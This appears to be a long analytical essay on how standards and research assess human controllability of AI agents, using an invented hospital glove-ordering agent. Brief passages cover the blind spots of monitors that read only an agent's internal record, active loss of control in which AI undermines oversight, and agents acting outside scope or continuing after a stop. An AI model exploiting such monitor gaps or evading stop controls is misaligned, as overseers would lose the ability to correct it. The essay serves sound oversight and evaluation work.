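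Much of the practical disagreement is about whether the person must check for problems or the system must report them. People usually check a tool, but they expect a teammate to mention anything that looks odd. Shneiderman could accept an alert about a repeated order as a feature of a good appliance, while the teaming school would call it a teammate's duty. A programmer would write much the same code in either case.

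A quality model should prompt an evaluator to test for the alert. In the draft of ISO/IEC 25059, transparency is the entry that comes closest to covering an order that is odd but not dangerous. Yet CEN's examples of appropriate information are mostly general facts about the system, such as its components, design choices and assumptions. They would not prompt anyone to check whether the clerk was told about last night's glove order. The teaming school has found a real omission here, although the committee could fix it by adding one sub-characteristic, without changing the rest of the model.

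### Extensions for AI agents

Others have begun to extend the ISO model for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) presents a small formal language for service level agreements and an accompanying quality model. These agreements are contracts in which a provider promises a measurable quality, such as a response time below 50 milliseconds.

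Jouneaux and Cabot add autonomy to ISO/IEC 25010 as a sub-characteristic of interaction capability. They define autonomy by how much interaction the agent requires from its user, so an agent that often asks for more information is less autonomous. They write that no existing quality model discusses how an agent's autonomy affects its interaction with the user. That is a little unfair to Kuwajima and Ishikawa, whose paper they cite and who wanted to rename usability because of proactive systems.

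Autonomy is hard to promise in a contract. A faster response is nearly always better, but it is unclear whether the hospital should demand more autonomy or less. An agent that asks the clerk about every order has very little autonomy and saves her little work. The agent in the invented month asked her nothing and sent four wrong orders. The useful amount lies in between and depends on which orders the agent asks about, not just how often it asks. Autonomy in this sense also differs from control, since an agent may never need the clerk's help and still stop as soon as she tells it to.

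In this model, Jouneaux and Cabot group explainability with transparency and interpretability under a new characteristic, "understandability". The ISO committee put transparency under interaction capability, so its classification already differs between two extensions of the same standard. For interpretability, AgentSLA includes measures based on SHAP and LIME, two techniques that estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. One measure is the error in SHAP's estimates. An evaluator can calculate this error without asking users, and so without learning whether the clerk understands the order for gloves.

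The hospital could not add a measure of its own, such as the share of wrong orders stopped in time, because the language accepts only its built-in measures. Jouneaux and Cabot call this a limitation and plan to remove it. They also describe the quality model as only partly validated, because they had discussed and refined it with industrial and research partners but had not yet formally tested it in new projects.

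In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) describe a different weakness of the standards, which is that ISO/IEC 25010 and 25059 list characteristics but define neither levels of quality nor a procedure for assessing them. They had read only the titles, scopes and previews of the ISO standards, and SQuaRE does describe its evaluation process in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 25040. But they are right that a hospital could not use either quality model to determine how much user controllability is enough.

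AgentStripes breaks broad qualities into 40 capabilities that an assessor can check in one released version of an agent. Four of them come under human oversight:

- Actions with real-world effects wait for a person's approval, or have other limits that prevent serious harm.
- Someone outside the agent can pause or stop a run.
- The agent can ask the user about an unclear request.
- Someone can undo an action or compensate for it, or the agent holds back the effect until a person confirms it.

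Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate grade for the strength of the evidence. For the ward's agent, a manual describing a pause button would be weak evidence. The button's code would be stronger, a recorded run in which the button worked would be stronger still, and an independent test would be the strongest. Grading the evidence separately is a useful addition to the ISO approach because it distinguishes how good a control is from how well anyone has checked it.

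Fixed rules then turn the ratings into a level between 0 and 7 stripes. Most capabilities only add to a score, but a poor rating on any of nine can keep the agent's level low, however well it does elsewhere. From the third stripe upwards, the developer or an outside tester must demonstrate certain safety behaviours in actual runs.

Naik and colleagues tried the model on 30 public agent projects, with language models judging only the code and documentation. Without evidence from runs, no project could earn more than two stripes. Seventeen projects earned one stripe, one earned two, and the other twelve could not be placed because the judges had not seen the necessary files. When the judges reassessed the same evidence, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed which evidence the judges saw. The levels therefore depend heavily on which evidence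 an assessor looks at. Naik and colleagues say they have not yet validated the levels. They set the thresholds by their own judgement and revised some rules after seeing the first results.

The choice of gates also matters for human control. Approval or other limits on consequential actions are a gate, but the ability to pause or stop a run is not, so an agent that nobody can interrupt can make up for this with strong scores elsewhere. Monitoring is the capability closest to the clerk's problem, and it requires signals that let a person or another system notice unusual behaviour "in time to act". Naik and colleagues class monitoring and the emergency stop as emerging practices, which count only when they raise the score, so an agent that sends its orders at night and alerts nobody would lose no points for it.

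## The case for treating control as a safety property

Under AgentStripes, an agent that nobody can interrupt can make up the lost points on other criteria. A safety engineer would object to this. If the ward's agent ordered drugs as well as gloves, a clear screen and a quick response would not compensate for having no way to stop a dangerous order.

One argument for treating control as a safety property is that a person can stop a system only if its developers have built the functions to do so, and a pleasant interface cannot make up for a missing function. On this view, control belongs in the same category as fail-safe mechanisms and hazard warnings, and an evaluator should check it even when every user is happy with the product.

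### Two conditions for controllability

The most detailed account of control as a function is ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the specification TS 8200 to which the guidance on user controllability refers. Controllability here is the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. A developer can achieve it by meeting two conditions:

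- The system can represent its states to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

A state is a stage of operation. An order on the ward might be waiting, dispatched or cancelled, and the agent might be running or paused. ISO/IEC recommends that each state last long enough for someone to test it or act on it. An order the agent sends at noon waits for 18 hours, which is easily long enough, but one it sends at 5:58 a.m. waits for only two minutes, which is too short.

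For the first condition, a controller can observe a system by querying it for a value, receiving a signal from it, or watching what it physically does. The clerk can look up an order on her screen and see the boxes piling up in the corridor. She receives no signal, so she learns about a night order only when she checks or when the gloves arrive.

The second condition holds on the ward as long as an order is waiting. ISO/IEC distinguishes necessary conditions for a change of state from sufficient ones. The clerk's click is necessary but not sufficient to cancel an order, because the supplier must also still have the goods.

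TS 8200 also separates safety from correct operation. In ISO/IEC's example, an AI system wrongly predicts that a borrower will not repay and blocks a loan. The system has failed, but it has not necessarily entered an unsafe state. The ward's glove orders are the reverse case. For four nights the agent ordered gloves when a scanner reported an empty shelf, as its developers had built it to do, and this created an unwanted surplus.

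ISO/IEC counts uncertain states as unsafe. This strict rule would change the ward's design. A reading that could mean either a broken scanner or an outbreak would count as unsafe until someone found out which. Developers cannot always list such states in advance, especially for systems based on deep learning.

### Control points, handovers and costs

TS 8200 has its own vocabulary for the parts of control. The ward examples in the table are illustrations.

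| Term | Meaning | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Control point | Part of a system's interface where someone can apply a control | The cancel button, the pause button, the target for glove stock |
| Span of control | The control points that serve a particular purpose | For glove orders, the cancel button and the glove target |
| Engagement of control | A controller takes over a set of control points | The clerk logs in at eight and the agent confirms that she is in charge |
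| Disengagement of control | A controller releases a set of control points | She logs out at the end of her shift |
| Cost of control | The resources that control uses up, and its effects on the surroundings | Her time, and any shortage that a cancelled order causes |
| Out-of-control state | An unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions | The ward loses its connection while the agent keeps sending wrong orders from a remote server |

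A stop button can be a poor control because its span of control is too wide. Pausing the agent would stop the surplus gloves, but also the dressings and syringes. Changing the glove target is more precise, although the target's designer may have meant it only for routine planning. ISO/IEC accepts ordinary functions like this as a way to achieve control.

When the ward clerk logs out, she releases the control points (disengagement), and nobody takes them over (engagement) until morning. The hospital could transfer control to a night nurse, but a transfer only hands over the means of control, and the nurse might accept the login and never open the screen. ISO/IEC also calls for handovers to stay within reasonable limits of time and complexity, with little interruption to either side, so phoning the nurse about every order would be a bad solution.

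Exercising control takes effort and can also have side effects, some of them irreversible. If the clerk cancels forty boxes of gloves because she suspects a faulty scanner, and the ward really does have an outbreak, her three clicks could leave the ward short of gloves.

ISO/IEC calls control effective if it works as intended, uses the correct span, and happens when the system can be controlled for that purpose with acceptable side effects. The timing condition is valuable because a cancellation at eight in the morning would not meet it.

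The out-of-control state is less helpful. ISO/IEC lists causes such as lost communication, limited resources and security problems, which all prevent the system from receiving or obeying an instruction. The agent was never in this state during the invented month, because it would have obeyed the clerk at any hour. She gave no instruction because she was asleep.

### An interface, a function and a controller that may be a machine

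According to ISO/IEC, its quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, emphasizes the interface through which a controller acts, while TS 8200 focuses more on the functions that make control possible.

Suppose the hospital's IT department can block the agent's purchasing account by typing a long command. The command is too hard for the clerk to use, but a better screen could let her block the account herself. Redesigning the screen would not help if the system had no way to block the account.

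The two documents are more similar than the contrast suggests, and should not be treated as separate standards for user interfaces and machinery. The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 takes the terms "controller", "control point" and "engagement of control" from the same vocabulary as the other document, and user controllability already requires timely intervention.

In TS 8200, as in that draft, the controller need not be human. ISO/IEC treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI work and an external agent that controls it. That agent could decide when to intervene using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

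A program may be a better controller than the clerk for preventing harm, because it runs at all hours and is not affected by boredom. An engineer who cares only about safety could reasonably remove her from the process altogether, but people who ask for human control usually don't want that.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit on monitors that read only a system's internal record. If two runs leave identical records but the system departed from its goal in only one, such a monitor must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help.

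A broken scanner and an outbreak can leave the same record on the ward, showing an empty shelf and a sent order. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as a nurse looking at the shelf or a second sensor weighing the boxes. Li and colleagues call the point where this information enters an anchor. Without it, a program cannot be certain which event occurred, but it could still be right most of the time by treating repeated orders as suspicious.

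Li and colleagues also derive how far apart such checks may be. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were correct, then all *L* steps between two checks are correct with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. For this to reach a chosen target *τ*, the largest allowable number of steps is:

L* = ln τ ÷ ln p, rounded down

In the paper's example, *p* is 0.95 and *τ* is 0.5, which allows 13 steps. For the ward, a *p* of 0.99 and a *τ* of 0.9 would allow ten orders between checks. The agent sends about 13 orders a day, so checking once each morning would not be enough. Even the limit of ten is optimistic, because 0.99 is the ward's average, and *p* must be a minimum that holds for every order, including those based on a broken scanner.

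### Intervenability and its odd place under security

ISO/IEC 25059 already includes intervenability, a property that suits the safety position. It is the degree to which an operator can intervene in an AI system's functioning in time to prevent harm or hazard. Intervenability resembles user controllability but has a narrower purpose. The clerk needs user controllability to cancel an order because she prefers another brand of glove, and intervenability to stop an order that could hurt someone.

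ISO/IEC calls intervenability "more fundamental" than operability, which emphasizes the user interface. Intervenability depends on being able to observe the system's state and move the system from an unsafe state to a safe one. ISO/IEC gives little argument for the ranking beyond the aim of preventing harm, but it is easy to justify, because a control must work to prevent an accident, and one that works can do so even if it is awkward to use.

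The requirement that a person can intervene in time already includes part of operability. If a nurse has three minutes to stop a drug order and needs four to find the control, the control has failed even though the function behind it works.

Designers also have to decide which state is safe. Pausing the ward's agent seems safe when there are too many gloves, but if the shelf really is empty, a pause could leave nurses without any. A better safe state might be a fixed weekly order that continues while the agent is paused. ISO/IEC allows for such differences by making the extent of intervenability depend on the situations in which people use the system.

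The first edition of ISO/IEC 25059 placed intervenability under security, which was partly defensible because the 2011 product model had no safety characteristic. The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 has one, with sub-characteristics that include hazard warning and fail safe, which is a product's ability to enter a safe state after a failure. The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 includes the whole safety branch but keeps intervenability under security, beside confidentiality and integrity.

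arc42 describes security as the protection of information and data, with access that matches each person's authorization. Stopping a wrong drug order fits this description poorly. There is something to be said for the placement, since an intruder could lock the operator out. But a broken scanner is not an intruder. An evaluator working through the safety branch would check that the agent issues a hazard warning and might never ask whether anyone can act on it. ISO/IEC could fix this by moving one line of a table.

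### Meaningful human control

In a separate line of work, which began with weapons, control means much more than being able to stop the machine. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organization. By 2014 the concept was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu take it to combine human understanding, the ability to intervene and traceable responsibility, but they acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted.

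The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the term a theoretical basis in 2018. They adapted an account of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

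- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, its capabilities and its possible effects.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain tracking with a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity, so it tracks temperature alone. The ward's agent tracks the scanner's reading. On most days that reading matches the ward's needs, so the agent appears to track the needs, but it still follows the reading when the scanner is broken.

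Tracing is a more lenient condition than it first appears, because one engineer at the company who understands the agent and its effects could satisfy it even if the clerk understood nothing. A stop button satisfies neither condition, because it doesn't make the agent respond to the ward's needs or help anyone understand what the agent might do.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wanted something that engineers could use, so they turned the two conditions into four properties of the whole system of people and machines:

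1. The designers state where the system can operate and where it morally ought to, and the AI stays within those limits. On the ward, the agent might be able to order scarce masks but have no business doing so while the intensive care unit is short of them.
2. People and AI have compatible pictures of the task, the setting and each other's abilities. The clerk needs to know that the agent believes its scanners, and the agent needs to know when she is off shift.
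3. The relevant people have both the ability and the authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI does and the decisions of people who know that they are morally responsible. From the surplus gloves, an investigator should be able to find out who agreed to the six o'clock dispatch.

The second property accounts for a failure that neither of TS 8200's conditions would reveal. A driver may believe that an automated car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. Nobody is then steering, even though the car can still report its state and obey instructions.

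Researchers in engineering, philosophy, design and other fields developed the four properties through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with automated cars and AI-based hiring, but did not test them. This weakens the properties as a basis for a quality model. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also accept that the moral limits in the first property will remain blurred, and that checking them requires deliberation rather than a yes-or-no test. An evaluator could use the properties to decide what to ask, but could not calculate a score from them.

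### How people lose control

Recent work on advanced AI has returned to the question of what control is. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin and colleagues (2026) complain that even extensive discussions of losing control seldom first establish what would be lost. Their framework draws on control theory, the study of how managers control organizations, and cybernetics, which is the study of feedback and regulation in machines and living things.

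One of its concepts is requisite variety, the cybernetic principle that a controller needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances. The clerk can cancel an order or pause the agent, but if a scanner fails every night, she also needs a way to make the agent ignore that scanner. By this principle, a single stop button will rarely be enough, and an evaluator should compare the available controls with the things that can go wrong.

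Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control to varying degrees through AI far less capable than a superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. On this view, the hospital could lose some control over its purchasing with just a good agent and a busy clerk, even if the agent never rebels.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) is named after two safety engineering methods that analyse accidents as failures of control. It collects several rival accounts of loss of control, including one by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

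TS 8200's out-of-control state can cover active loss of control, if the system stops accepting instructions. It does not cover passive loss of control, which is what happened on the ward. A safety case limited to functions would therefore miss the kind a reliable agent is most likely to cause, because a supervisor who never finds a mistake has little reason to keep checking.

The same paper cites the view that loss of control is a harm in itself, alongside losses of money or life. If so, the ward is harmed by losing control of its orders even in a month when every order is right. This would strengthen the case for putting control under safety, but it uses "safety" more broadly than usual, since most hospitals would not report a correct order for gloves as a safety incident just because nobody supervised it.

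### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a way to reduce risk. Article 14, as Li and colleagues summarize it, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context.

The article itself specifies that overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. Most of these requirements concern what a person knows and notices.

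These duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as many medical devices.

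An agent that only orders gloves would probably not count as high-risk, so the hospital could run it without meeting Article 14. That threshold makes sense for safety, but it means that a clerk who wants to control an ordinary agent cannot rely on safety law to give her a way to do so.

### Controllable in principle

A critic could accept everything in TS 8200 and still say that it describes the wrong property. The ward's agent can show its state and follow instructions, so it is controllable, but the clerk did not control it. Controllability is of little use to her if it depends on someone else being at the screen or on her being awake at three in the morning.

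ISO/IEC claims less than the critic supposes, which partly answers the objection. It calls controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight. Without the function, the clerk can't stop an order, however well trained or attentive she is, so it makes sense to check whether the function exists before assessing her.

TS 8200 provides only part of the answer. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that giving people final authority is not enough unless they also have the ability to use it. A driver may be entitled to take over an automated car at any moment but have lost track of the traffic, or have lost the skill through lack of practice. A manager may have the final say on whom to hire but sign whatever list the AI produces. Their definition of ability includes skill, tools and time, so a car that alerts its driver at the last second reduces the driver's ability to take over.

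They adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems that puts the three quantities in order:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

The clerk satisfies the rule during the day, when she has both the authority and the ability to cancel any waiting order. At night she still has the authority but almost no ability, because she is at home and nobody has told her about the order. Under the rule, the hospital must either give her the ability, perhaps with a later dispatch time, or stop holding her responsible for what the agent orders while she sleeps. The manager who accepted a six o'clock dispatch with no alerts is a better candidate for the blame, having had both the ability and the authority to change the arrangement.

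A safety engineer could also reply that the system should depend less on the clerk and hold every doubtful order until someone approves it. This is clearly right for a drug with a dangerous dose, but for gloves the engineer would first have to weigh the risk of a delay during an outbreak.

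## Can controllability be tested separately from the person in control?

A tester can check in an afternoon whether the "pause" button on the ward's agent works. Checking whether clerks notice a wrong order and press the button in time takes much longer, and the result is less certain. Developers would save a lot of work if the first test could replace the second.

The quick test is enough if control depends only on the product, but on the ward the button worked and none of the wrong orders were stopped. The car industry has tested both controls and drivers for about twenty years, and its experience suggests how far the two can be tested separately.

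### Testing the stop function

ISO/IEC TS 8200 divides controllability testing into verification and validation. In systems engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it serves its purpose in use. In TS 8200, verification includes functional tests, such as whether a stop command has the right effect, and non-functional tests, which typically cover qualities such as speed. Validation can also be retrospective, which normally means using records from a system already in use.

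On the ward, a functional test would apply the TS 25058 checks to every combination of command and state, including a pause command given while the agent is restarting after a crash or is halfway through sending an order. The second case is a likely place to find a fault, because the supplier may have accepted the order while the clerk's screen still shows it as waiting.

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Component Testing* why one trial of each combination is not enough for AI agents, though it might be for simpler software. An agent can take different actions from the same starting point, and many failures come from the way its planner, memory and tools work together. A stop command might work while the agent is counting stock but fail after it has handed an order to another program. The tester therefore has to interrupt many complete runs and report how often the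 agent stops.

The result can also go out of date when the developer updates the agent. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on the validation of such systems and found only 14 that dealt mainly with validity over time, compared with 105 on agents' behaviour.

A functional test is easy to repeat, since a program can send thousands of stop commands overnight. This is a strong reason to test the function by itself. The hospital can be far more certain that the button works than it can ever be that its clerks will press it in time, and if the button fails, there is no point in testing the clerks.

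However, the functional test covers only part of control as ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines it. The specification adopts an engineering definition in which control means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any difference. The button is used only for the correction, so if the clerk does the monitoring and comparing, a complete test has to include her.

### How carmakers rate control

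ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, addresses hazards caused by faults in their electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list possible malfunctions, such as a car braking for no reason, and the situations in which each could happen. They rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to the situation, and its controllability.

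ISO 26262 defines controllability as the ability of the driver or other people involved in a situation to avoid harm by reacting in time, whereas TS 8200 treats it as a property of the system. ISO 26262 divides controllability into four classes, with percentages as guidance.

| Class | Meaning | Drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage |
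| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | From 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), engineers assume an average driver in suitable condition and with standard training. They add the ratings for severity, exposure and controllability to determine how strict the safety requirements must be. The highest total, 10, comes from severity 3, exposure 4 and controllability 3, and leads to the strictest level, ASIL D. If the same event is in controllability class C2 instead of C3, the requirements drop by one level.

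A carmaker may therefore build its braking software to a less strict standard if it can show that drivers cope with false braking. This gives it a commercial interest in a favourable rating, and means the quality of the evidence from drivers matters.

*CoP ADF* (2022) is a code of practice for automated driving functions from EUCAR, the European carmakers' association for joint research. It spreads questions about control across the whole development process. When engineers choose a concept, they have to consider whether the driver can take back control at any time and whether the necessary actions are intuitive. During design, experts try out a prototype, including its failures and limits. Before approving the function, the developer checks whether drivers perceive its signals quickly enough and take over when they have to. After the car goes on sale, the developer looks for misuse and for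 drivers who have lost their skills.

The carmakers therefore test some properties of the product before they test drivers, and a working control is not enough for approval. They allow expert assessments in place of trials with ordinary drivers. These assessments are easier to arrange but harder to check. Galaske, Farid and Bengler point out in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* that an earlier industry code, RESPONSE 3, recommended expert reviews without setting quantifiable requirements for them.

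### Where the rule of twenty comes from

Under RESPONSE 3, if 20 out of 20 ordinary drivers in a trial handle a situation successfully, the developer may conclude that at least 85 per cent of all drivers would. This criterion follows from a short calculation.

Let *p* be the share of all drivers who can handle the situation. If the developer picks 20 drivers at random, the probability that all of them succeed is *p* to the power 20. With a *p* of 0.85 this is about 0.039, so a perfect result would happen less than 4 per cent of the time. Researchers commonly reject an assumption that would make their result less likely than 5 per cent. The lowest value of *p* that survives this test is:

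p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861

The developer can then say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 86 per cent of drivers would succeed. Nineteen drivers would have been just enough to show 85 per cent.

Suppose that one of the 20 fails. The developer now needs the probability of at most one failure, which is the chance of none plus the chance of exactly one:

p²⁰ + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.784

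A single failure lowers the result from 86 to 78 per cent. With the same method, the number of drivers needed grows quickly when a developer wants to prove more.

| Drivers who succeed | Share of all drivers, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | At least 78% |
| 20 of 20 | At least 86% |
| 29 of 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 of 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 of 299 | At least 99% |

ISO 26262 accepts 20 successes as evidence for class C2, although that class starts at 90 per cent and the test shows only 86 per cent. Showing 90 per cent would take 29 drivers without a failure. Class C1 would take 299, also without a failure, which is hardly practical in a simulator, so engineers have to support that rating in other ways.

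Good systems can also often fail this test. If 95 per cent of drivers can handle a situation, the chance that 20 in a row succeed is only 36 per cent. A developer could reduce this problem by testing 59 drivers and allowing up to four failures. Passing would still show that at least 85 per cent of drivers can handle the situation, and the same good system would pass 83 per cent of the time. But the developer has to fix these numbers in advance, because adding drivers after a disappointing result would make the calculation invalid.

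### Twenty clerks and one wrong order

The hospital could use the same method by recruiting 20 clerks from different wards and having each supervise the agent for a simulated morning while doing her usual work. One of the agent's orders would be wrong because a scanner had failed. A clerk would pass if she cancelled that order before dispatch and left the necessary orders alone. Without the second condition, a clerk could pass by cancelling every order.

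If all 20 succeed, the hospital can conclude that at least 86 per cent of similar clerks would stop a similar order in similar conditions. It could not conclude this from one clerk who stopped 20 orders, because her results would be little evidence of how others would do.

The choice of clerks also matters. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving simulator experiment with 24 people, which would satisfy the rule of twenty. But they were all aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits how far their results apply. A hospital that tested only its youngest office staff would have the same problem.

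The timing of the test matters most. All 20 clerks may succeed at ten in the morning, but all 20 will fail if the test recreates the night orders of the invented month. The hospital therefore has to report the time of day along with the percentage who succeed.

Even if every clerk tested catches the mistake, up to 14 per cent of clerks could still miss it. That might be acceptable for gloves but not for a dangerous drug.

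### How quickly drivers take over

Many researchers have studied what happens when an automated car hands control back to its driver. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself until it signals the driver to take over. The researchers measure how long the driver takes to put her hands on the wheel or press a pedal, and how well she drives afterwards.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers on a simulated motorway in non-emergency situations. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had only been watching the car drive, and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. A designer who allowed six seconds would leave about half the drivers who had been reading without enough time.

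The type of signal can matter even more. In experiments by Frederik Naujoks and colleagues, with 21 or 22 drivers, everyone had their hands on the wheel within seven seconds when the request came with a sound. When the request was only visual, the slowest drivers took more than 20 seconds. With a pass mark of seven seconds, the version with sound would meet the rule of twenty and the visual-only version would fail badly, although the steering wheel and pedals were the same.

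This is strong evidence against testing the controls alone. The sound is part of the product, but its value is apparent only when somebody has to notice it. On the ward, two agents with identical "pause" buttons could produce very different results if one sent the clerk a message about a repeated order and the other just added a line to her screen.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers took longer to take control if they had been using a handheld device or doing something else that made them look away from the road. They were faster if they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment.

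Because people improve with practice, each person's first attempt deserves close attention. An average over ten takeovers can make drivers seem better prepared than they would be after months without one. The ward's clerk might see hundreds of correct orders before the first wrong one, so the hospital would learn little about how she performs in an ordinary week from a test in which every fifth order is wrong. Experience with reliable automation can also make people worse at taking over. EUCAR lists loss of driving skill and too much trust in the automation as the main long-term risks.

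A faster reaction isn't always better. Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator five or seven seconds to deal with an obstacle. Those given seven seconds reacted later but handled the car better and accelerated less sharply. A clerk who cancels a suspicious order at once may likewise do worse than one who spends ten minutes looking at the shelf, provided the second clerk still meets the deadline. A good pass criterion would therefore depend on the outcome and not reward speed for its own sake.

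Gold's result also complicates an attractive shortcut. For any intervention to succeed, several delays have to fit into the time available:

time to notice + time to decide + time to operate the control + time for the system to stop ≤ time available

People adjust their pace to the time they think they have, so measuring the last delay in a laboratory and adding the others from an earlier study of clerks may give the wrong total. An engineer can use figures from another system as a first estimate, but should then check the total with people who use the real system.

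### When there is no driver

The automotive approach depends on someone being able to react. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that controllability will generally have to move to class C3 once a car mostly drives itself, because the person inside may be untrained or unable to drive.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest a different way to assess cars that have no driver at all. Half of these engineers work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company. They split controllability into two properties:

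- Transferability is the vehicle's ability to switch from its main driving system to a backup and reach a safe state before a fault becomes dangerous.
- Predictability is how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to their own response.

Testers can measure transferability by deliberately causing faults and recording how quickly the vehicle detects the fault, how soon the backup takes over, how often it succeeds and where the vehicle stops. The classes run from T0, a seamless switch, to T3, where there is no backup or the backup cannot achieve a safe result. Shinde and colleagues base the class on the lower confidence limit of the success rate, so ten successes are weaker evidence than a thousand, as in the rule of twenty.

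They also compare what the vehicle is designed to do with what it achieves on a particular road. For example, a car might be designed to pull over onto the hard shoulder (T1), but if parked vehicles block the shoulder, it can only stop in its lane (T2). The developer then has to qualify the claim, collect more evidence or keep the car off such roads.

Predictability requires several checks, including whether the vehicle's signals agree with its movements and whether it brakes suddenly for no visible reason. Another check compares two times:

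time when the vehicle's intention becomes clear ≤ time when the person must decide − time the person needs to respond

If a pedestrian has to decide within five seconds and needs one and a half seconds to respond, the vehicle's intention has to be clear within three and a half seconds. The worst result among the checks determines the predictability class, from P0 to P3. A poor class worsens the overall rating, so a vehicle with a reliable backup (T1) that regularly confuses pedestrians (P3) would end up in C3.

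Shinde and colleagues offer this as a supplement to ISO 26262, so their rating would not replace the official class. They describe the formula for combining the results as illustrative, and engineers would still have to set the thresholds for each type of vehicle and road.

The proposal illustrates how to test an agent without a supervisor. A tester could unplug the ward's scanners at night, with no clerk present, and measure how often the agent switches to a fixed weekly order before the next dispatch. The hospital could repeat the test as often as it liked. A good result would show that the agent handles its own faults well, but the clerk would have no more power to stop an order she disagreed with.

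A test without a driver still involves people. Pedestrians' behaviour becomes more important, and Shinde and colleagues want studies with human observers to check predictability. On the ward, the equivalent of the pedestrians would be the nurses who use the gloves.

### Measures for software agents

ISO/IEC has no formula yet for user controllability, but car testing suggests some candidates for software agents. The figures in the last column are invented.

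| Candidate measure | How to work it out | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Time of the last action that takes effect after the stop command − time of the command | Pause at 10:00:00, last order leaves at 10:00:45: 45 seconds |
| Reversible share | Actions that someone can still undo when the agent halts ÷ actions since the last check | 2 of 13 orders still waiting: 0.15 |
| Scope adherence | Runs with no action outside the authorized limits ÷ all runs | 29 of 30 days: 0.97 |

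Time to halt has to be measured to the agent's last real effect, not to a change on the screen. A tester should report the slowest halt as well as the average, and should include any tasks the agent has scheduled for later, since an agent that appears to have stopped might still place a scheduled order.

The share of reversible actions should be reported separately for harmless and harmful actions because, like task completion, it gives every action the same weight. The tester also has to decide what counts as undoing an action. Returning surplus gloves costs money and takes a nurse's time, so it is a weaker form of reversal than cancelling the order.

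To measure scope adherence, the hospital first has to write down what the agent may do, for example order only from approved suppliers, for this ward, and up to a certain quantity. It also matters whether adherence is measured per order or per month. An agent that stays within its limits on 99.9 per cent of orders would have about a 67 per cent chance of completing a month of 400 orders without a breach, if breaches were independent. Thirty clean runs in a row would support a rate of only about 90 per cent.

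Scope adherence and time to halt measure different things, since an agent could stay within its limits but be impossible to stop, or exceed them but stop at once when told to. Good adherence is valuable because the clerk has to intervene less often, but it does not replace a working stop control.

A tester can measure time to halt and scope adherence without a clerk, but the reversible share depends on when somebody gives the command. In the invented month, a night nurse who paused the agent just before dispatch on the fourth night could have cancelled one of the four wrong orders, but by eight o'clock it was too late to cancel any of them.

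The developer and the hospital could therefore divide the work. The developer could report the reversible share for several delays after a mistake, perhaps five minutes, one hour and ten hours. The hospital would find out how long its clerks take to notice a mistake. A clerk who usually takes an hour needs an agent with a good one-hour figure, however well it does at five minutes.

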